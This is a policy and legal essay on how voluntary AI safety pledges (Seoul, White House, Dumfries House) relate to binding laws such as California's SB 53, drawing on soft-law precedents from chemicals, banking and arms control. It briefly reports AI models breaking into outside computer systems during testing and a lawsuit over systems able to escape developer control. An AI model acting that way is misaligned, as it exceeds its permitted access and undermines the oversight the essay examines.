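The contact point could not fine Gamma or order it to change. Its findings matter mainly when others act on them. In 2009 the British contact point found that the mining company Vedanta had not properly consulted an indigenous community in India about a planned bauxite mine. Vedanta rejected the finding. The Church of England sold its Vedanta shares in February 2010, and that August the Indian government refused permission for the mine under its own forest laws. The finding was one of several sources of pressure, but it meant investors had an official document to rely on.

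Since 2023 the Guidelines have also asked companies to look for and address harms from the technology they develop. A complainant could therefore bring an AI case, using the Seoul Commitments as evidence of what a company considered responsible. The difficulty is that sixteen of the twenty Seoul signatories come from China, the United Arab Emirates or the United States. China and the United Arab Emirates do not adhere to the Guidelines, and the American contact point has traditionally declined to rule on whether a company observed them.

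### When a broken promise becomes deception

American law gives public promises more force. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

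The White House commitments of July 2023 had no enforcement mechanism of their own. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that a company that broke them could face FTC action under section 5 of the FTC Act, because the agency had previously acted against companies that broke public promises.

Google offers a close precedent. In 2011 the FTC accused it of deception over Buzz, a short-lived social network, partly because Google had said that it followed the US–EU Safe Harbor, a set of privacy principles that companies could choose to adopt. Google settled by accepting an enforceable order that required twenty years of privacy audits. The next year it paid $22.5 million over a charge that it had broken that order.

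A case under section 5 of the FTC Act would be harder to make over the Seoul commitments than over a privacy promise. Privacy promises concern the customer's own data, whereas few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to set thresholds for severe risks. A company could argue that it meant its promise when it made it, but that defence is weaker if the company changes its mind and leaves the promise on its website, because new customers will reasonably think it still applies. Even then, only the FTC can enforce section 5, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

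The FTC is now looking at AI companies' safety claims. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC had not accused either company of breaking a Seoul pledge.

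State governments have gone to court under similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These cases mostly concern harm to users and rely on general assurances of safety, which would be harder to prove false than a specific promise with a date.

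California's SB 53, the law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, is better suited to claims about catastrophic risk. It bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's frontier models or how the company manages those risks. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation without showing that a customer relied on the statement. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

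A large developer would break this rule on false statements if it announced that it had kept its Seoul promises while knowing it had ignored its own thresholds. Saying nothing would not break the rule, but the developer's duty to publish a framework limits how much it can leave undisclosed.

Voluntary commitments may also matter after an accident, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry do. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a commitment which companies widely follow and experts support can become the standard of reasonable care. But following common practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care. In a 1932 American case, tugboat owners lost two barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held that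 a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So the eight signatories without a framework could not rely on each other's example to show that they took reasonable care.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). By 13 November no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

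California courts have applied this law to voluntary statements before. In 2002 the state's supreme court allowed a campaigner, Marc Kasky, to sue Nike over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. But in 2004 California's voters narrowed the law, and a private claimant must now have lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet this condition by showing that it had to spend resources responding to the conduct, and the four groups will probably have to show this.

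The groups rely mainly on the companies' statements about danger rather than their promises to address it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. Such warnings help to show that the companies knew of the risks, but not that any particular practice is illegal, which is harder to prove.

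A claim based on the pledges themselves would be narrower and probably stronger. Plaintiffs could identify a promise, a date and a failure, and ask the court to order the company to correct what it had told the public. The claim could not produce a general freeze, because the companies never promised one. Using executives' candid warnings as the main evidence against them may also lead other executives to say less about the risks they see.

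## How soft law becomes hard law

In 2025, a large AI developer that published no safety framework had at worst broken a promise. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish one. This is an example of hardening, in which a non-binding commitment becomes more binding, more precise or easier for outsiders to enforce. Much of the Seoul text has hardened quickly, but the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous has barely hardened.

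### Three measures of hardness

The usual way to measure hardness comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They rate a commitment on three scales:

- Obligation: whether the parties are legally bound, so that others can judge their conduct by legal rules.
- Precision: how clearly the text defines what the parties must, may or must not do.
- Delegation: how much authority outsiders have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

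A commitment can be strong on one scale and weak on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives outsiders almost no authority. A commitment can also harden one scale at a time. In 1985 governments made a binding treaty to protect the ozone layer, but its duties were so general that they required little. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise limits, and the parties later created a procedure for reviewing compliance.

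Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, say that soft law begins wherever a commitment is weak on any of the three scales. They would therefore call the 1985 ozone treaty partly soft, although most lawyers would call it binding. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain why both usages survive. A judge has to decide whether a text binds the parties, whereas negotiators can choose how hard to make it.

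None of the scales measures how much a rule requires. Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept content separate because a declaration and a treaty can contain the same words. A promise can therefore become harder law while requiring less, which is roughly what has happened to the promises made at Seoul.

| Measure | The Seoul Commitments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The companies described their commitments as voluntary | Low |
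| Precision | The promise to publish a framework has a date, but each company sets its own thresholds | Moderate |
| Delegation | No outsider can rule on compliance, and companies need only explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Low |

This closely resembles the Helsinki Final Act, which the five authors describe as explicitly non-binding and moderately precise, and as giving outsiders little authority.

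### Five routes to hard law

Governments can turn a non-binding text into a treaty. Since companies cannot join treaties, an AI treaty would require each government to impose the rules on its own companies. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no thresholds for dangerous models.

Legislators can also turn soft law into hard law directly, by passing a statute. They take something that careful companies already do, require it of every company above a certain size and attach a penalty. When California passed SB 53, its legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public.

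Voluntary technical standards can gain legal weight without any change to their wording. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, writes voluntary food standards. In 1995 a new trade agreement gave those standards legal weight by allowing countries that followed them to presume that their food safety rules were lawful. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act.

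Companies can also make their promises legally binding by contract. Many clothing brands had voluntary codes on factory safety before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, brands began signing a binding agreement with two global unions. The agreement provided for independent inspections and arbitration. The unions later brought cases against two brands, one of which settled for $2.3 million. No AI company has signed a comparable contract over its Seoul promises.

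The last way soft law becomes hard law is through judges using a voluntary text to decide what a reasonably careful company would do. In 2021 a Dutch court relied partly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights when it ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, compared with 2019. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024 because it could not settle on a percentage for one company, though it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The voluntary text helped to establish the duty but was too imprecise to determine the size of the cut. A court asked to enforce an AI company's vague threshold would have the same difficulty.

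### When soft law weakens hard law

Most writers treat soft law as a step towards hard law or a useful addition to it. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments and companies that dislike an existing rule may also promote a new text to confuse or undermine it. They often choose soft law because they lack the support to pass anything harder. Shaffer and Pollack expect this mainly where powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs. When those states agree, soft and hard law tend to reinforce each other.

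Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which each side promoted its view in whichever international body seemed most favourable. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found a similar pattern in the law on military force. Supporters of humanitarian intervention have used non-binding statements about a "responsibility to protect" against long-standing binding rules, which has made those rules less clear.

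One drawback of hardening is that once a soft text has legal consequences, the people who write it bargain harder and share less. For example, a few months after the Codex Commission's standards acquired legal weight, its members had to vote on safe levels of growth hormones in beef, which the EU had banned. The standards passed by only 33 votes to 29, and the United States soon used them in a trade case against the EU.

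AI companies have a comparable reason to promise less. In 2024, a developer that failed to follow its own safety framework risked embarrassment. In California, the same developer now risks a fine, which it can avoid by writing a weaker framework.

### From chemical guidelines to a treaty

In the 1980s many poorer countries were importing pesticides that richer countries had banned at home, often without knowing about the ban. Two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme, responded in 1989 by adding a consent procedure to their voluntary guidelines. Each government named an office to receive information about listed chemicals and to decide whether to allow imports. Exporting countries were expected to make their companies follow that decision.

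In 1992, the Earth Summit in Rio called for the voluntary procedure to be fully working by 2000, possibly through a binding agreement. Formal negotiations began in March 1996 and took two years. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998, and it took effect in February 2004. Between those dates, they kept the voluntary procedure running but adapted it to the convention's text.

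This is an unusually clear case of hardening, because the convention kept the basic procedure and made it compulsory. The subject was also especially easy for governments to agree on. The procedure required exporters to respect a decision that the importing country had already made, but it banned nothing itself. After nine years of practice, governments also knew that the paperwork was manageable.

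Even so, some parts became weaker. Under the voluntary scheme, one country's ban could be enough to start listing a chemical, but the convention requires notices from two regions of the world. All the parties must also agree before a chemical is listed, and a few countries have used this rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006. Delegation came last, as the parties did not create a committee to review compliance until 2019, when they gave up on consensus and approved it by 120 votes to 6.

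### From human rights principles to statutes

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. Under the principles, companies should carry out due diligence by looking for harm to people in their operations and supply chains, acting on what they find and reporting on it. A UN text drafted in 2003 would have placed human rights duties directly on companies, but governments refused to adopt it. The Guiding Principles succeeded partly because they created no new legal duties.

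France turned due diligence into a legal duty in March 2017. Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm. Parliament also approved fines of up to €10 million, or €30 million where a failure caused damage, but the Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect. It held that terms such as "human rights" were too broad to support a punishment when the legislature had not said which rights it meant. Courts can still order a company to improve its plan, as a Paris court did with the postal company La Poste in December 2023.

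The EU followed in 2024 with a directive that covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. It let victims sue under common European rules and required governments to set maximum fines of at least 5 per cent of turnover. Opposition from business and several governments grew almost at once. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, drop the common rules on lawsuits, lower the fines and delay the start until 2029.

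The two histories suggest that duties to follow a procedure become binding law more easily than duties to achieve a result. They also show that a statute can be less secure than it looks. The Rotterdam Convention would be difficult to undo because so many governments would have to agree, but the EU weakened its directive before any company had to comply with it.

### Seoul's paragraphs in later laws

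The EU's AI Act is the first major law to compare with the Seoul pledges, but it did not really result from them. EU governments had settled its main terms by December 2023 and gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 details how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

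California's SB 53 is more closely connected to the voluntary promises because it requires companies to publish the same kind of document. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both in force from January 2027, are similar enough for one column to cover all three states.

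| Seoul paragraph | EU code of practice | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Is it now a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Companies assess risks throughout a model's life and fully before release | Developers explain how they assess catastrophic risks. In California they also publish summaries of the results | Yes |
| II. Set thresholds | Companies define measurable levels of risk and justify them | Developers explain how they set and check thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes, but the company chooses the level |
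| III. Keep risk below the thresholds | Companies apply safeguards until the risk is acceptable | Developers describe their safeguards and apply them as described | Yes, though the states leave the choice of safeguards to the company |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model that is too risky | Companies go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable | Developers explain how they take risks into account when deciding on release | No express ban |
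| V. Keep investing in these abilities | Companies keep their tests up to the state of the art | Developers review their frameworks regularly | In part |
| VI. Follow the earlier paragraphs and assign responsibility | Companies assign roles and resources and report to the EU's AI Office | Developers comply with their own published frameworks | Yes |
| VII. Be open with the public | The AI Office receives the full documents, and the public may see only summaries | Developers publish their frameworks, with some redactions | Yes, more fully in the states |
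| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Companies normally use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developers explain how they use outside evaluators. Illinois adds independent audits | Yes, and it now goes further |

Paragraph VI has changed the most. At Seoul, companies promised to follow their own policies, and a company that broke this promise would face only criticism. In California, a large developer must now "implement, and comply with" its framework, and failing to do so carries the same maximum penalty as making a false statement about it.

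Delegation has gone beyond anything the companies promised. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The states also created duties absent from the Seoul text, such as reporting serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

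The laws do not cover the same companies as the Seoul text. They can bind a large developer that never signed it, but not a signatory that earns too little or stays out of these markets, which is still held only by its promise. California's governor signed SB 53 only sixteen months after the summit, much faster than the almost six years it took for the UN's human rights principles to lead to the French statute.

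### Why the promise to stop did not harden

Two US state legislatures tried to make paragraph IV a legal duty. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, with a similar ban on deployment, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53.

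Vagueness is only part of the explanation. There is no accepted measure of how much catastrophic risk from a model is unreasonable, and the French fines show what can happen when a legislature tries to punish a breach of a broad standard. But courts apply standards of reasonableness every day, and regulators keep unsafe drugs off the market without an exact formula. A ban on deployment would also have let a government stop a company from selling its main product, so companies had much more reason to fight it than a duty to publish a document most of them already had.

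The EU has come closest to turning such pledges into hard law. Under its code, a company proceeds with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. xAI signed the safety chapter of the code, and its framework of June 2026 contains almost the same undertaking. The company still makes the judgement, but the AI Office can examine it, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Europe has not set a fixed point at which a company must stop by itself.

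Under SB 53, California can indirectly enforce an AI company's promise to stop. If the company's framework states that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one would break the law. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave the promise out of the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a commitment in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically enforceable in California.

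An order that President Trump signed in 2026 lets developers give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the arrangement is voluntary and that officials cannot block a launch.

### The White House commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a short text also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later reports list under its owner, SpaceX. It followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control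 that developers should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

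Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Calling a promise moral adds nothing to its legal force and, if anything, suggests that the signatories had no legal obligation in mind. The agreement does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

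The government then set up a task force to follow the promise. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents would "not be tolerated", but *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) notes that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

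The dates came on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
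| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these firm deadlines, but some are worded more firmly than others. A company that pledges to hire an auditor by 31 December breaks its word if it misses the date, whereas a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can keep its word by trying. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House used "will aim" for the measures in general, which would soften all of them. There is no date for finishing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to cover.

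| Measure | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: voluntary, with no penalty | Low: still voluntary, still with no penalty |
| Precision | Low: four kinds of control and no dates | Moderate: five dated steps, most of them easy to check |
| Delegation | Low: auditors and board committees review the controls, but no outsider can rule on compliance | Slightly higher: a government task force also follows progress, but it has no announced power to rule on compliance |

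The commitment has therefore hardened, mainly by becoming more precise. This is useful because a journalist will be able to ask each company on 1 January to name its auditor. But an auditor may not find much without a standard to apply, and the companies have until the end of January to write their own standards. The commitment is also less demanding than the Seoul text in one important respect, since none of its four layers requires a company to set a threshold for intolerable risk or to stop if a model crosses it.

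The White House commitment could still prove to be either a step towards law or a substitute for it. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. That fits the worry that a voluntary text can take the pressure off legislators. But Congress was deadlocked before the companies signed, and the state laws still apply to them, so the commitment has not yet displaced any binding rule. If Congress overrode the state laws and cited the four layers as an adequate replacement, companies would no longer have the duties California now imposes, and the commitment would have helped to weaken hard law in the way Shaffer and Pollack describe.

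## How soft law decays, and which outcome is more common

California, New York and Illinois turned most paragraphs of the Seoul commitments into legal duties in little more than two years. Other voluntary texts have collapsed almost as quickly, or have survived for decades with little effect on conduct. Soft law decays when signatories leave, weaken its terms or stop following them, and they can do this without announcing it.

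### Forms of decay

| Form | What happens | How easily outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Members leave | Easily, if somebody keeps a public list |
| Dilution | Members rewrite the text so that it requires less | Fairly easily, if the old version is still available |
| Silence | Members stop reporting on what they have done, or never start | Less easily, because a missing report attracts little attention |
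| Replacement | A new and vaguer pledge takes the old one's place | Less easily, because the old text may still formally exist |
| Non-observance | The members and the text stay, but conduct does not follow | Only with independent evidence of what members do |

The forms of decay can overlap. A group of banks that promised to cut carbon emissions went through the first two within a year.

### The banks that left

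The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed down to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any emissions that remained. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025), which held more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025).

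The exits began in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The six largest American banks had all left by early January, and Canadian banks followed. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) attributes the first departures to fear of lawsuits.

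The alliance responded in April 2025 by dropping the requirement that members align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Its new guidance also gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In August the alliance paused its work and asked the remaining members whether it should stop having members and continue as a source of guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

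Loosening its climate policy did not save the alliance, probably because the change did little to reassure banks that feared an antitrust suit. Those banks were worried about belonging to a group of competitors with a common climate policy.

Some banks left the alliance but kept their climate targets. *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, by the campaign group Sierra Club, reported in March 2025 that Wells Fargo had dropped its targets but that the other five big American banks still had theirs. The Sierra Club considered those targets too weak. The alliance's guidance also remains public, but outsiders no longer have a common standard for comparing one bank with another.

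A sister group for asset managers made the opposite choice. It suspended its work in January 2025, after the investment company BlackRock left. In October it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities" (Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). The organisation survived by giving up its central promise, so counting the voluntary schemes that still exist would make soft law look more durable than it is.

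### The chemical companies that stayed

American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to reduce pollution, but each set its own target, as AI companies set their own thresholds. Members assessed themselves once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

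King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used reports that American factories must file with the government about their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study had three main steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. For instance, a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
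2. They estimated how much pollution to expect from each facility, given its size and line of business, and compared this with what it actually emitted.
3. They averaged the results for each company and checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more than their peers had been more likely to join. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit.

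The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the same period. A member could therefore have announced a large cut in pollution and credited Responsible Care, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the credit was doubtful. AI companies' progress reports have the same limitation, since a company may report something it would have done anyway.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Poor performers can join an association to improve their image if it cannot keep them out, and members can save effort by adopting the code only on paper if the association cannot check on them.

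Later research found that the programme had mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for companies' choice to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same economists and also from 2013, found that membership cut accidents by 69 per cent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method put the reduction at less than one accident per 100 plants. The effects on pollution and accidents may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

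Responsible Care grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996 and did not weaken its text. Anyone judging the programme by its membership would have thought it was thriving.

The industry later fixed some of these weaknesses. Responding to the research in a student newspaper in 2002, an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, now counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo third-party checks (*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025). The studies of pollution and accidents end before these changes, so they cannot show whether the reformed programme works better.

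### Scoring the White House commitments

Nobody has comparable data on AI companies' conduct, but one study has measured what they disclose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and nine others joined later. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

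The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent. The original seven companies averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent.

Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief would need in order to copy it, had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, and it is the lowest either way. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results.

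These scores do not mean that the companies kept about half of their promises:

- **A zero may only mean silence.** Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail could help an attacker.
- **A point may have cost nothing.** The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images scored 92 per cent, partly because companies that make neither received full marks. The average for the eight companies that do make them was 84 per cent.
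- **Good conduct may have other causes.** All sixteen companies described what their models can do, as any company selling a product would.
- **A single date cannot show a trend.** The study measured disclosure at the end of 2024, so it cannot show whether observance was rising or falling.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is another reason for caution. Its members signed detailed codes and assessed themselves every year, so they would probably have scored well on a test of their documents while doing no better than non-members on pollution.

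The researchers most strongly criticize the design of the White House commitments. The government set up no way to monitor the companies or report publicly on what they did, so there was no regular report that people would notice had stopped. The voluntary commitments outlived Joe Biden's binding executive order on AI, but perhaps only because no one was responsible for ending them.

### Whether new pledges replace old ones

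On 4 December 2026 King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about how people should develop and use AI. They are named after the Scottish house where the King had met technology leaders in September. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, along with academics, officials and charities.

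The principles include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and a call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that each has practical implications, such as a chance to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health or justice. No organisation checks whether companies comply.

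It is unclear who, if anyone, has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that published the text, names participants but no signatories in its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* nevertheless calls the companies signatories. A company that helped to draft the principles or welcomed them in a press release has not necessarily committed itself to them, so anyone judging the pledges should ask each company whether it accepts the principles as its own promise.

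Successive pledges can reinforce each other if the later text repeats the earlier promises or makes them more precise.

| Text | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Testing before release, security for model weights, marking of AI-generated content | Thresholds for intolerable risk |
| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework, thresholds and a promise to stop | Little, since its list of best practices covers all eight White House subjects |
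| White House accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors and a committee of the board | Thresholds and the promise to stop |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Human appeal, the environment, and fair sharing of benefits and burdens | A deadline, a threshold or a promise to stop among its ten principles |

The Seoul text clearly reinforced the one before it. The two texts of 2026 add new subjects, but neither repeats Seoul's most demanding promise. Although they do not cancel that promise, companies, ministers and journalists may stop asking about the Seoul text. A company asked an awkward question about its thresholds can now answer that it supports the King's principles.

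Thesis9 is more hopeful, arguing that campaigners will be able to quote the principles against a company that ignores them. That is true of the right to appeal to a human, which a company either offers or does not, but much less true of prudence, which nearly any company can claim.

Companies can prevent this kind of replacement with fairly little effort. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each one. If every company kept such a page, old pledges would stay visible when new ones were added.

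### Soft law that stays soft and works

Some non-binding texts have lasted for decades and changed what governments do. In 1987 seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of guidelines on exporting missiles and their parts. Under the strictest rule, members should refuse to export rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, except in rare cases. The regime is not a treaty and has no penalties. Each of its 35 members applies the guidelines through its own export licences. Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that another member does not take the order.

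The regime helped end a joint missile project between Argentina, Egypt and Iraq around 1990, but it could not stop North Korea, which never joined, from selling missiles. The regime has also begun to loosen. In 2020 the United States failed to persuade the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, then announced that it would treat many of those drones more leniently anyway.

Banking supervisors have relied on soft law for even longer. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed that an international bank should have capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the original rules, a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary business loans, but only $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, because mortgages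 counted at half weight.

The Basel standards have never become a treaty, yet more than 100 countries adopted the 1988 rules. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has reviewed its members' regulations and published grades. In 2014 it rated the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Members still delay when it suits them, and Britain has postponed its version of the latest standards to January 2027. Many banks that met the capital rules still needed rescuing in 2008, so compliance does not guarantee success.

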